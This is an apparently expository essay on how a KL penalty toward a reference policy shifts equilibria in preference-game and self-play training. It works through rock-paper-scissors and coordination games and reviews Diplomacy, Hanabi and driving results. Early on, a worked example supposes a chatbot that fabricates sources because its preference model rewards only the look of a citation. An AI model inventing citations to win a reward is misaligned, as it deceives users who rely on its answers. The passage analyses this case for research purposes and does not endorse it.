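A game with two responses shows how sharply the equilibrium depends on β. Suppose a chatbot can answer a factual question with or without a list of sources. The reference model adds sources in 1% of its answers, and the preference model used in training prefers the answer with sources 70% of the time.

If a share p of the opponent's answers have sources, an answer with sources wins 0.7 − 0.2p of the time, and an answer without them wins 0.5 − 0.2p. The difference is 0.2 whatever the opponent does, which makes this game solvable by hand. The equilibrium odds of an answer with sources are

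(0.01/0.99) · exp(0.2/β)

In the Nash equilibrium without a penalty, both players always give sources. The table shows how close the penalized equilibrium comes to that. It also shows how well the resulting policy would do against the reference if actual users judged them, under two assumptions. The first is that the preference model is right, and users also prefer sources 70% of the time. The second is that the chatbot invents its sources and the preference model rewards only the look of a citation, so users who check the sources prefer the plain answer 70% of the time.

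| β | Answers with sources | Exploitability in the training game | Users prefer it to the reference, if the signal is right | Users prefer it to the reference, if the signal is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.186 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.129 | 56.9% | 43.1% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 0.001 | 69.7% | 30.3% |

At β = 0.1, the anchor almost entirely prevents the chatbot from inventing sources if the signal is wrong. If the signal is right, the same anchor keeps the chatbot giving the worse answer 93% of the time, because the reference model gave that answer. As with replies A and B earlier, the anchor shifts the equilibrium in the same way in both cases, so we can only determine whether it protects against a bad signal or preserves a flaw by using information from outside the training game.

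The policy shifts from one regime to the other over a narrow range of β. The odds are even at β ≈ 0.044, and reducing β fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.02, turns a rare behaviour into a nearly universal one. As with one learner, the anchor holds back responses that are unfamiliar or only slightly preferred. If the preference model favoured sources 90% of the time instead of 70%, the advantage would double to 0.4 and the share at β = 0.1 would be 36% instead of 7%. The anchor therefore holds back a flaw less when the training signal rewards it strongly, and the same is true of a real improvement.

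At the β of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used, an advantage of 0.2 can overcome reference odds of about 70 billion to one. The penalty can still restrain the policy, because two complete texts can easily differ in probability by more than that. For example, a 200-token reply whose tokens are each on average 12% less likely than those of its rival is about 100 billion times less likely overall.

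### When preferences run in a circle

With only two responses, the equilibrium can move only towards the reference or away from it, but with three it can also move in other directions. For example, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0 turns rock-paper-scissors into a preference game with cyclic preferences. In this example, both players are anchored to a reference that plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each.

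The reference overuses rock, but at β = 0.1 the penalty adds more probability to paper, which beats rock, than to rock itself. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, paper rises by 3.2 percentage points, rock rises by 1.7 and scissors falls by 4.9.

| β | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Win rate of an opponent who always plays paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash equilibrium) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
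| 0.01 | 33.4% | 33.8% | 32.9% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 35.0% | 36.6% | 28.4% | 53.3% |
| 1 | 48.7% | 28.6% | 22.7% | 63.0% |
| Unlimited (reference) | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 62.5% |

We can check the row for β = 0.1 against the equation. Against an opponent who plays this mixture, rock wins 45.9% of the time, paper 53.3% and scissors 50.8%, counting a tie as half a win. If we divide these win rates by 0.1, take exponentials and multiply by the reference probabilities, we get three numbers in the ratio 35.0 to 36.6 to 28.4, which is the mixture we started from.

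The equilibrium moves sideways because the penalty is lower for rock than for the other moves. If all three moves won equally often, both players would play a great deal of rock. At equilibrium, rock must therefore win less often than the other moves, by enough to offset its lower penalty. This happens only if the opponent plays more paper and less scissors. Both players are in the same position, so both end up playing extra paper.

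A policy trained against a copy of itself can therefore differ from the Nash equilibrium in a way that doesn't resemble its reference. Checking whether the trained policy overuses rock would reveal only a small part of the reference's influence. This requires cyclic preferences, and how common those are in real comparisons of chatbot answers is a separate question.

The last two rows of the table show that the policy at β = 1 is slightly easier to exploit than the reference. A weak incentive first replaces some of the reference's scissors with paper, because rock is common and paper beats it. But only scissors beats paper, so an opponent who always plays paper now does slightly better. As β decreases, exploitability therefore rises slightly before eventually falling to zero.

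The reference also matters less than you might expect from its percentages, because only the logarithms of its probabilities enter the equation. If the reference played rock 90% of the time and the other moves 5% each, it would play rock 18 times as often as paper instead of twice as often, but for small β the displacement would be only about four times as large.

### How the displacement shrinks as β falls

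In the example with sources, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.02 nearly removed the displacement. In rock-paper-scissors, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the loss of scissors from 4.9 points to 0.5, about a factor of ten. The results differ because the two games have different kinds of Nash equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors has a fully mixed equilibrium, in which every move has positive probability. All the moves win equally often there, so nothing in the payoffs favours one over another, and even a tiny penalty has some effect. To see how much, take logarithms of the equation for π* and rearrange:

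(Pπ*)(y) = β·log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + a constant

When β is small, π* is close to the Nash equilibrium and the logarithms barely change, so the differences between win rates are proportional to β. If the Nash equilibrium is unique, the displacement of π* from it is also proportional to β, because win rates depend linearly on the policy.

For our reference, the calculation gives an increase in paper of (2/3)·ln 2·β, or about 0.46β, an equal decrease in scissors, and no change in rock. The extra rock in the table is a correction that grows roughly as β² and becomes visible only at larger penalties. A weak penalty therefore moves probability only from scissors to paper, which shifts the equilibrium at right angles to the direction of the reference. Exploitability in this range is about 0.23β.

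The example with sources has a strict pure equilibrium: one response is best, and any other response does strictly worse against it. Suppose the alternative y wins only 1/2 − m of the time against the best response a. Near the equilibrium, where the opponent almost always gives a, the odds of y relative to a are approximately

( π_ref(y)/π_ref(a) ) · exp(−m/β)

This falls exponentially as β goes to zero. In our example m is 0.2, and halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the share of answers without sources from 0.45% to about 0.00002%, a factor of some 22,000. In rock-paper-scissors, halving a small β only halves the displacement.

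Many games have equilibria between these two cases, in which some responses are mixed and others never appear. The probabilities of the mixed responses then move in proportion to β, while those of the losing responses shrink exponentially. Both results hold only when β is small enough, and how small depends on the reference. The exponential decline starts only once β times the logarithm of the reference odds is smaller than m. If the best response is e²⁰⁰ times rarer than its rival under the reference and m is 0.2, the best response becomes more likely than its rival only when β is below 0.001.

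A developer can't judge the displacement from β alone. When a question has one clearly better answer that the reference already gives fairly often, a β of 0.01 causes almost no displacement. With the same β, the policy may still almost never give an excellent answer that the reference almost never writes. If people like two answers exactly equally, their odds stay at the reference odds for every positive β. Any mixture of the two is then a Nash equilibrium, so the reference determines which equilibrium the policy reaches and doesn't move it away from one.

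### Does training reach the calculated equilibrium?

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) compared learned play with a calculated equilibrium in a counting game. Two players take turns adding 1 or 2 to a running total that starts at 0, and whoever reaches 7 or more wins. A player can force a win by leaving the opponent on 1 or 4, because every move from those totals allows a winning reply. The first player can therefore always win by starting with 1.

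In KLENT, Ota and colleagues' algorithm, an entropy penalty with a fixed strength (their α, which is β here) determines the equilibrium. A second penalty, whose strength they write as β, discourages departures from the policy's latest version and only slows each update. They prove that in games of limited length, KLENT converges to the logit QRE, the policy in which each move's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the move's expected payoff given how both players will continue.

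The equilibrium was calculated at penalty strengths of 0.03 and 1 by working backwards from the end of the game. It was close to perfect play at 0.03 and noticeably softer at 1. KLENT was then trained at a strength of 1. After 100 episodes, its policy and its estimates of each move's value were close to the calculation only for positions near the end of the game, because accurate values spread backwards from the final moves. After 2,000 episodes, both matched the calculation.

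The same backward calculation shows how the displacement builds up. A win is scored as 1 and a loss as −1, with the strength set to 1 (equivalent to β = 0.5 if a win counts 1 and a loss 0). On a total of 5, a player can win at once by adding 2, and does so 88% of the time. The share of correct moves falls to 84% on a total of 3, 81% on 2 and 77% on the opening move. It falls because a player who gives away a winning position early may get it back when the opponent errs. Less is therefore at stake in earlier moves, so the penalty has more influence on them. The first player ends up winning about 66% of games instead of all of them.

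At a penalty strength of 0.03, the chance of missing the immediate win on 5 is about 10⁻²⁹, which illustrates the exponential decline at a strict equilibrium. In lost positions, the moves are nearly equal in value, so the player chooses almost at random.

This is good evidence that the equation predicts where training ends when the game is small and the algorithm provably converges, but weak evidence about language models, because nobody can calculate the equilibrium over all possible texts to compare it with the trained policy. Even in a very small game, a penalty can be too weak to make training converge. In matching pennies with equal prizes, the Nash equilibrium is uniform, so an entropy penalty of any strength doesn't move it. Yet with the other penalty held at 1, Ota and colleagues' policies converged at an entropy strength of 0.5 and kept cycling at 0.3.

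For Go and four other board games, Ota and colleagues trained an agent with an entropy strength of 0.03, then tested it by always playing its most probable move. This is a reasonable way to remove the deliberate randomness when the reference is uniform, because the most probable move in the equilibrium then also has the highest expected payoff. In the counting game, choosing the most probable move recovers perfect play even at a strength of 1. This method would not work for the chatbot anchored at β = 0.05, because its most probable answer still leaves out the sources that the preference model rewards.

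## When a game has several equilibria, which one does the reference select?

With a positive β, a preference game has exactly one regularized equilibrium, even if the unpenalized game has many Nash equilibria. As β falls to zero, the regularized equilibrium approaches one of them, and the reference determines which. The choice matters little when the Nash equilibria are equally good for everyone. But in games where the players share an interest, some equilibria can be much better than others, and the reference can lead training to a bad one.

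### The nearest equilibrium in a zero-sum game

In two-player zero-sum games, and likewise in preference games, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(π₁, π₂) be player 1's payoff, so player 2's is −u(π₁, π₂). Let (π₁*, π₂*) be the regularized equilibrium, and let (ν₁, ν₂) be any Nash equilibrium of the unregularized game.

As in the uniqueness proof, a player who leaves the equilibrium policy loses β times the new policy's divergence from it. If player 1 switched to ν₁, and separately player 2 switched to ν₂, we would have

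u(ν₁, π₂*) − β·KL(ν₁‖π_ref,₁) = u(π₁*, π₂*) − β·KL(π₁*‖π_ref,₁) − β·KL(ν₁‖π₁*)

−u(π₁*, ν₂) − β·KL(ν₂‖π_ref,₂) = −u(π₁*, π₂*) − β·KL(π₂*‖π_ref,₂) − β·KL(ν₂‖π₂*)

When we add the two lines, u(π₁*, π₂*) cancels. Writing K for the sum of the two players' divergences, we get

u(ν₁, π₂*) − u(π₁*, ν₂) = β·[ K(ν‖π_ref) − K(π*‖π_ref) − K(ν‖π*) ]

The left side can't be negative. A player 1 who uses ν₁ gets at least the value of the game against any opponent, and a player 2 who uses ν₂ never lets player 1 get more than that value. Therefore

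K(π*‖π_ref) + K(ν‖π*) ≤ K(ν‖π_ref)

No Nash equilibrium is closer to the reference, in total KL, than the regularized equilibrium. If the reference gives every action some probability, the regularized equilibrium also approaches the set of Nash equilibria as β falls to zero. In a zero-sum game that set is convex, so exactly one Nash equilibrium has the smallest total KL from the reference, and the regularized equilibrium converges to it.

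The rock-paper-scissors example with the rock-heavy reference satisfies the inequality. Its equilibrium at β = 0.1 is 0.051 nats from the reference, and the Nash equilibrium is 0.057 nats away. The equilibrium at β = 0.1 can be nearer to the reference in KL and still move sideways towards paper, as it did in the example.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. People are evenly split between A and B, and prefer either one to C. Every mixture of A and B is then a Nash equilibrium. If the reference gives A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%, the nearest of these mixtures is 75% A and 25% B, which keeps the reference's 3:1 odds of A to B. This mixture remains the limit as β falls even if A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C only 60% of the time, because C disappears and the difference in how often A and B beat it stops mattering.

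The starting point of training can have the same effect as a penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) studies an update rule with no penalty in preference games where some Nash equilibrium gives every response positive probability. If the rule converges, it reaches the Nash equilibrium nearest in KL to the starting policy. With a uniform start, this is the most random equilibrium. Language models usually start this kind of training at the reference, so removing the penalty would not necessarily remove the reference's influence on which equilibrium they reach.

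Uniqueness also holds in larger zero-sum games. *NashPG* (2025) covers two-player games with successive moves and hidden information, and finds that there is exactly one solution for each pair of references. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) covers networks of many players whose payoffs come from pairwise interactions and add up to zero. Such a network can have several Nash equilibria, but it has only one QRE for any positive entropy penalty.

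### Two players who want to agree

The proof fails when the players want the same thing, because their payoffs no longer cancel. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each gets 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ.

This game has three Nash equilibria. Two are conventions, in which everyone chooses A or everyone chooses B. In the third, each player chooses A two thirds of the time, which leaves the other player indifferent between A and B. Both players prefer the B convention.

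Suppose both have the same reference, which chooses B with probability r. If a partner chooses B with probability p, then B earns 2p on average and A earns 1 − p, so B's advantage is 3p − 1. The equilibrium condition is

p/(1 − p) = r/(1 − r) · exp( (3p − 1)/β )

When β is very large, the only solution is p = r, the reference itself. We can follow this solution as β decreases.

| β | Share of A, reference 80% A | Share of A, reference 60% A |
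|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (reference) | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 40.9% |
| 0.5 | 95.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | less than 0.01% |

Both references favour A, but the first leads to the worse convention and the second to the better one. The outcome switches when the reference gives A a probability of two thirds. Against a partner who plays the first reference, A earns 0.8 and B earns 0.4, so both players move towards A, which makes A even more attractive. Against the second reference, A earns 0.6 and B earns 0.8, and the same process leads to B. The path can't cross p = 1/3, because the two actions earn the same there and the equation holds only if the reference also gives B a probability of exactly one third.

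Lowering β eventually removes exploitability in a zero-sum game, but here it makes the outcome worse when the reference assigns A a probability of 80%. The players end up almost always choosing A and earning about 1 each, when they could each earn 2. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so a test for profitable deviations by one player would not detect the problem.

The rule that the reference selects the nearest equilibrium also fails. With the 60% reference, the A convention is 0.51 nats from each player's reference and the B convention is 0.92 nats away, but the path leads to B. The nearest Nash equilibrium is the mixed one, at about 0.01 nats, and neither reference leads there. In this game the reference works more like a first guess about how the partner will play, and whichever action does better against that guess becomes the convention.

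When β is small, the game also has solutions that are not in the table. With the 80% reference, two appear when β falls below about 0.505. In one of them, at β = 0.2, both players choose B 99.98% of the time despite the reference. Training that starts at the reference will not reach this solution, but players who already follow the B convention would stay there.

### The path from a uniform reference

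McKelvey and Palfrey used the same construction to select among Nash equilibria. With a uniform reference, the path from random play is the principal branch of the logit QRE. Theodore Turocy proved in 2005 that in coordination games with two players and two actions, this branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) restates his theorem and illustrates it with the payoffs of 1 and 2 used above. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action, here B, is the one with the higher expected payoff against a partner who flips a coin.

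The risk-dominant convention can have a lower payoff than the alternative. Suppose A paid 1.5 whatever the partner did, while B still paid 2 only if both chose it. Against a partner equally likely to choose either, B would earn 1 on average, so a uniform reference would lead both players to A. A reference would have to give B more than 75% probability to lead them to B, the better convention.

A uniform reference also depends on how someone divides up the actions. If the original game offered three versions of A that all counted as matching each other, a uniform reference over the four actions would put 75% on A and lead to the worse convention. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) uses the logit path to study how the presentation of a game affects play. In its example, two conventions pay each player $1.80 or $0.90, and the game also includes outside options. With one outside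 option, the path leads to the $1.80 convention.

The players' penalty strengths can also affect which equilibrium is selected. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) analyses two-action coordination games in which each player has a different β. If the second player's β is above a threshold, that player stays close to random and the first player follows its own preference, so the principal branch leads to the first player's preferred action. If it is below the threshold, the branch leads to the other action.

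There is no comparably simple rule for games with more than two actions. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) derives one for pure coordination games, in which players earn something only by matching, but with a logarithmic penalty instead of an entropy penalty. The derivation doesn't carry over to the logit or to coordination games in general. Even with the logarithmic penalty, a rule that works for two players fails in an example with three. No known formula predicts the selected equilibrium from the reference in a game of realistic size, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

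### A human reference in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a hard test because players need each other. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, and players seldom win without this help. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

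When a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. The scores always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum, and equal players would average 14.3%. But the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not apply with seven players, because two of them can both gain at the expense of the other five.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a search method anchored to a reference network trained to imitate moves from human games. On each turn, the program takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from this network. It then simulates many rounds in which the players choose among these actions simultaneously, and a second network estimates how good each outcome would be. In every round, each simulated player chooses from the reference,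 tilted toward actions with higher average payoffs so far, as in the one-learner formula. The program plays the average of its policies over all the rounds.

Jacob and colleagues proved two bounds for this procedure (their λ is β here). In any game, the final policy's divergence from the reference is at most about D/β, where D is an upper bound on a player's reward. In two-player zero-sum games, the policies also approximate a Nash equilibrium, with an exploitability of at most β times the largest value of log(1/π_ref), the same bound as in the preference game. Only the first bound applies to Diplomacy, and it is weak when β is small. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.001, it allows a divergence of 1,000 nats.

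Jacob and colleagues tested piKL by having one copy play against six copies of the imitation network, in 700 games for each setting. At β = 0.001, piKL scored 52.7%, against 46.5% for the same search without an anchor, each with a standard error of 1.7 points. They report that it improved on the unanchored search by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy at predicting human moves. At β = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves as well as the imitation network did, but its score fell to 21.1%.

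This comparison favours the anchor, because the six opponents were the reference itself. In a more varied test, the researchers drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight programs. piKL averaged 32.9% and the best unanchored search averaged 31.3%, with standard errors of 0.7 points. piKL again did better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The tournament with people

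In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added the anchor to self-play training as well as to the search. They trained two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, and compared them with DORA and BRBot. DORA learns by self-play from a random start with no human data, and BRBot learns the best response to six copies of the human imitation policy.

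The four programs then played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The table also gives results from a larger test in which the seven players were drawn at random from a pool of programs.

| Program | Training | Average score with people (50 games each) | Average score in the pool of programs |
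|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchored self-play, β of 0.01 and 0.1 | 27% ± 4 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchored self-play, β of 0.0001 and 0.1 | 26% ± 4 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | Best response to human imitation | 23% ± 4 | 18% ± 1 |
| DNVI | Unanchored self-play from a human-imitation start | did not play | 15% ± 1 |
| DORA | Unanchored self-play from a random start | 13% ± 3 | 13% ± 1 |

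The margins are one standard error. Diplodocus-High scored 14 points more than DORA, a gap of nearly three standard errors, so the anchored program very probably played better with people. Its lead over BRBot was only 4 points, with a standard error of almost 6. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, or show that Diplodocus beats the best human players. The best-rated person averaged 25% ± 6 over 13 games.

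The pool separates Diplodocus from BRBot much more clearly, but five of its eight standing members were anchored to human play. A program trained with the same kind of anchor was likely to do well in games with them.

DORA plays poorly with people, but it is strong at Diplomacy in some settings. It reached superhuman strength without any human data in a two-player, zero-sum version, and it does very well against copies of itself in the seven-player game. It struggles there against players who learned separately. Bakhtin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two programs, trained separately and equally well, could each look very weak among copies of the other because they had settled on incompatible equilibria.

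That is the coordination game on a larger scale. Supporting a neighbour's unit is useful if the neighbour expects the support and moves accordingly, and players can have many different conventions for when to offer it. Self-play finds one that works among copies of the same program. The score doesn't favour the one that people use, so a program that has to play with people needs information about them, which the human reference supplies. Three expert players reviewed DORA's games without knowing which program had played them. One wrote that it "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do". When playing Turkey, it repeatedly acted as if Russia would not attack. All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which one.

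DNVI helps separate the effect of the penalty from that of the starting point. It began as an imitation of human play but had no penalty for leaving it, and it scored only 2 points more than DORA in the pool. It also got worse at predicting human moves as training went on. Starting at the reference was enough to determine the convention in the two-action game but not in Diplomacy, apparently because a long training run passes through so many situations that human habits can erode one at a time. To limit this drift, one variant kept its changing policy out of the self-play games, and it scored higher, at 20%.

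### Why Diplodocus was less anchored than the players it imagined

A reference can both help a program predict its partners and restrain the program's own play. piKL uses the same penalty strength for both purposes, while Diplodocus uses different strengths.

When it searches for a move, Diplodocus draws a β for each player, including itself, from the values 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. High values represent players who stick closely to human habits, and low values those who calculate more. After working out how this mixed group would play, it chooses its own move with β = 0.0001. On the first turn, however, it uses higher values throughout and plays at β = 0.01, so that its openings are more varied and closer to those of people.

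The coordination game shows what a player gains from this. Suppose your partner has a strong penalty and keeps choosing A 80% of the time. If your penalty is equally strong, you also choose A 80% of the time and earn 0.72 on average. If you predict your partner correctly but use a weaker penalty yourself, with a β of 0.1, you choose A 99.5% of the time and earn about 0.80. Your policy moves away from the reference but towards your partner's convention, because you used the reference to predict your partner.

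BRBot takes this idea to its limit by assuming that everyone else plays exactly like the imitation network. Bakhtin and colleagues see two problems with this assumption. The network makes bad moves more often than people do, so BRBot learns to rely on blunders that real opponents seldom make. BRBot also overfits to the network's quirks. Including some weakly anchored players among the imagined opponents makes the group more competent while keeping its conventions human. The tournament scores are consistent with this explanation but too noisy to establish it.

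### Chess, Go and Hanabi

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, so a program can win without sharing its opponent's conventions. Jacob and colleagues used a human reference in these games to make programs play more like people. Monte Carlo tree search, the standard search method, already approximately optimizes an anchored objective, but with the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. Its c_puct setting controls how closely the search follows the reference.

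In chess, the reference was a network trained to imitate players rated about 1900, and it predicted their moves 53.2% of the time. Adding 50 steps of search with moderate anchoring raised the accuracy to 54.3%, and this version scored 88% against the network alone. In Go, the same approach raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5% and also scored about 88%. Weaker anchoring made both programs stronger but less human-like. With the weakest anchoring, the chess program scored 94%, but its accuracy fell to 52.4%, below that of the network alone.

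Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. They earn a shared score of up to 25 by playing cards in order. Their hints to each other are limited, so much depends on what a hint conventionally means. Jacob and colleagues compared search with and without a human anchor in a two-player version, at penalty strengths measured in points of the game's score.

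| β (points) | Human moves predicted | Score, both players searching | Score, partner is the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 | 21.2 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| Imitation network alone | 63.6% | 8.8 | 8.8 |

A mild anchor gave the best score in both columns, with standard errors below 0.2 points. But the unanchored search in the first row is closer to BRBot than to DORA, because it already assumes that the partner follows the imitation network and so can use the human convention. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the anchor still helps because the search relies on a learned model to estimate the hidden cards, and that model may become less accurate when play drifts away from the games it was trained on. No people took part in this test.

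### Driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examines how much human data a reference needs in simulated driving. It rewards a car with 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. That reward permits many ways of driving, so all the cars in a simulation could adopt habits that are safe among themselves but dangerous around people.

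The researchers trained a reference on recordings of human driving, then trained a new policy by self-play with a penalty for departing from that reference. The penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), swaps the arguments of the divergence used so far, so it becomes large when the policy drops an action that people often take. They tested the policy in 10,000 scenarios it had not trained on, where it controlled one car and the other vehicles replayed recorded human journeys.

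| Human data for the reference | All collisions, among copies | At-fault collisions, with human recordings | Off the road, with human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no anchor) | 1.0% ± 0.4 | 2.1% ± 0.5 | 0.6% ± 0.2 |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% ± 0.7 | 1.4% ± 0.4 | 1.4% ± 0.4 |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% ± 0.1 | 0.7% ± 0.3 | 1.4% ± 0.4 |
| 3 hours | 0.2% ± 0.1 | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 1.2% ± 0.3 |
| 30 hours | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 0.8% ± 0.3 | 1.1% ± 0.3 |

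Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little difference. However, the anchored cars left the road about twice as often. Cornelisse and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that the game has several equilibria, and the reference steers training away from the ones that work but look alien to people.

Some of the improvement probably came from slower driving rather than a different convention. The training method discounts later rewards, which encourages cars to hurry, and the unanchored cars finished their journeys in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the anchored ones. Their position differed from the human driver's by 13.3 metres along the direction of travel and 2.4 metres sideways, compared with 5.6 and 1.3 metres for the anchored cars. Driving too fast is the result of a badly specified reward, and it would be dangerous even if there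 were only one convention to learn. The anchored cars also collided less often when driving among copies of themselves, which suggests that they had become more careful drivers and had not merely switched to another convention.

The researchers also trained cars directly against the human recordings, without self-play. These cars had even fewer at-fault collisions with the recordings, 0.2%–0.3%, but more collisions with copies of themselves, 0.8%–1.2%. As with BRBot, a policy trained against a fixed version of other people's behavior did well against that version and less well elsewhere. The tests can't show how real drivers would react, because a recorded vehicle keeps to its path whatever the trained car does. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the anchored cars' at-fault rate rose to 2.1%–2.8%, though they still did better than unanchored cars.

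A larger reference gave a similar result in *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025). Its policy scored 0.741 on a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles human driving, compared with 0.710 for unanchored self-play. But Chang and colleagues also rewarded actions that were likely under the reference, and in their main experiment the pedestrians and cyclists followed human recordings during training. As Cornelisse and colleagues point out, this makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the anchor.

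A human reference supplies the convention of the people who produced its data. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trains cars for a new city by self-play while anchoring them to a policy from another city. The penalty for departing from that policy is meant to keep the driving human-like while still letting it adapt where the new city requires it. The old reference should help if the two cities differ only in road layout. But if their drivers have different customs, such as who gives way at a junction, self-play provides no evidence about the local custom, because every other car is a copy of the same policy. The policy would probably keep the old city's custom, for the same reason that the players with the 80% reference kept choosing A.

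## Why do training methods accept the displacement, and can they remove it?

Developers often add a penalty to self-play even when they want the Nash equilibrium and don't care about the reference. The penalty makes the standard learning rules settle in many zero-sum games where they otherwise never would, although they settle slightly away from the equilibrium.

### Why unpenalized learning circles the equilibrium

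A common learning rule multiplies each response's probability by exp(η·q(y)) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here q(y) is the response's win rate against the opponent's current policy, and η is the step size. Suppose two copies of a policy learn rock-paper-scissors this way, starting from 50% rock and 25% each of paper and scissors. Paper wins most often at first, so both copies play more of it. Scissors then becomes the move that wins most often, followed by rock, then paper again.

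The circles also widen. Let u be the Nash equilibrium, which plays each move a third of the time. One step changes KL(u‖π) by

log( Σ_y π(y)·exp(η·q(y)) ) − η/2

The 1/2 is the average of the three win rates against any opponent. Their average weighted by π is also one half, since a policy wins half the time against itself. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is never less than the average exponent, so the change is never negative, and is zero only when all three moves win equally often. A smaller step size slows the outward drift but doesn't stop it.

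The average of all the past policies can still approach the Nash equilibrium, but using it with a language model takes a lot of storage and compute. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer would have to store the past models and run them together.

A penalty makes the current policy converge because it makes the game strongly monotone. Let z stand for both players' policies together, and let F(z) be the gradients of their payoffs with the signs reversed, so that the players learn by moving against F. A game is strongly monotone if, for some μ > 0 and any two points z and z′,

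⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ μ·‖z − z′‖²

It is merely monotone if this holds only for μ = 0. The left side measures how quickly two learning paths at z and z′ approach each other. In an unpenalized zero-sum matrix game, this side is zero because the two players' contributions cancel. A learner taking tiny steps would therefore stay at a constant distance from a fully mixed Nash equilibrium.

With the KL penalty, the left side becomes β·[KL(z‖z′) + KL(z′‖z)]. The same two divergences remain in the proof that the regularized equilibrium is unique. Their sum is at least ‖z − z′‖² by a standard inequality, so the penalized game is strongly monotone with μ = β.

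### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, built an algorithm on this property, called magnetic mirror descent. (Their α is β here, and their magnet is π_ref.) At each step, a player calculates the payoff q_t(y) of every response against the opponent's current policy, then moves to the policy π that maximizes

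E_π[ q_t(y) ] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_t)

As in the KLENT algorithm, β and π_ref determine where training ends, while the step size η, which sets the penalty for leaving the current policy π_t, affects only the path. The solution has a closed form:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ [ π_t(y) · π_ref(y)^{ηβ} · exp(η·q_t(y)) ]^{1/(1+ηβ)}

In terms of log-probabilities, this is a weighted average of the current policy, with weight 1/(1+ηβ), and the best reply to the opponent in the penalized game, with weight ηβ/(1+ηβ).

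In rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.1 and η = 0.4, training starts at the rock-heavy reference policy, where the best reply is 35% rock, 60% paper and 5% scissors. The first step gives this reply a weight of only about 4%, so the policy moves to 50.0% rock, 26.2% paper and 23.8% scissors. As the policy shifts further towards paper, the best reply shifts too, and the steps spiral inward to the regularized equilibrium calculated earlier.

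Sokota and colleagues prove that each step divides the divergence KL(π*‖π_t) by at least 1+ηβ if η is at most β/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. In a preference game, we can subtract 1/2 from every win rate without changing anyone's incentives, so L is 1/2 and η can be as large as 4β. In the example, each step divides the divergence by at least 1.04, so 100 steps reduce it from 0.051 nats to 0.001 or less. Nan and colleagues prove the same rate for a closely related update in the preference game.

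The theorem assumes exact payoffs. For games with successive moves, it also requires representing policies as probabilities of whole sequences of moves. A simpler version, which updates each decision separately, converged in all four small games that Sokota and colleagues tried, including two kinds of poker, but they have no proof that it always will. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves a weaker result for a method from the policy-gradient family, which most deep reinforcement learning uses. The policy gets close to a regularized equilibrium at some point in the run, but the final policy may not be close to one.

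### The price of a smaller penalty

A smaller β puts the end point closer to the Nash equilibrium but slows convergence, because it weakens the pull at each step and forces the learner to take smaller steps. At the largest allowed step size, the convergence factor per step is 1/(1+4β²), so making β ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many steps.

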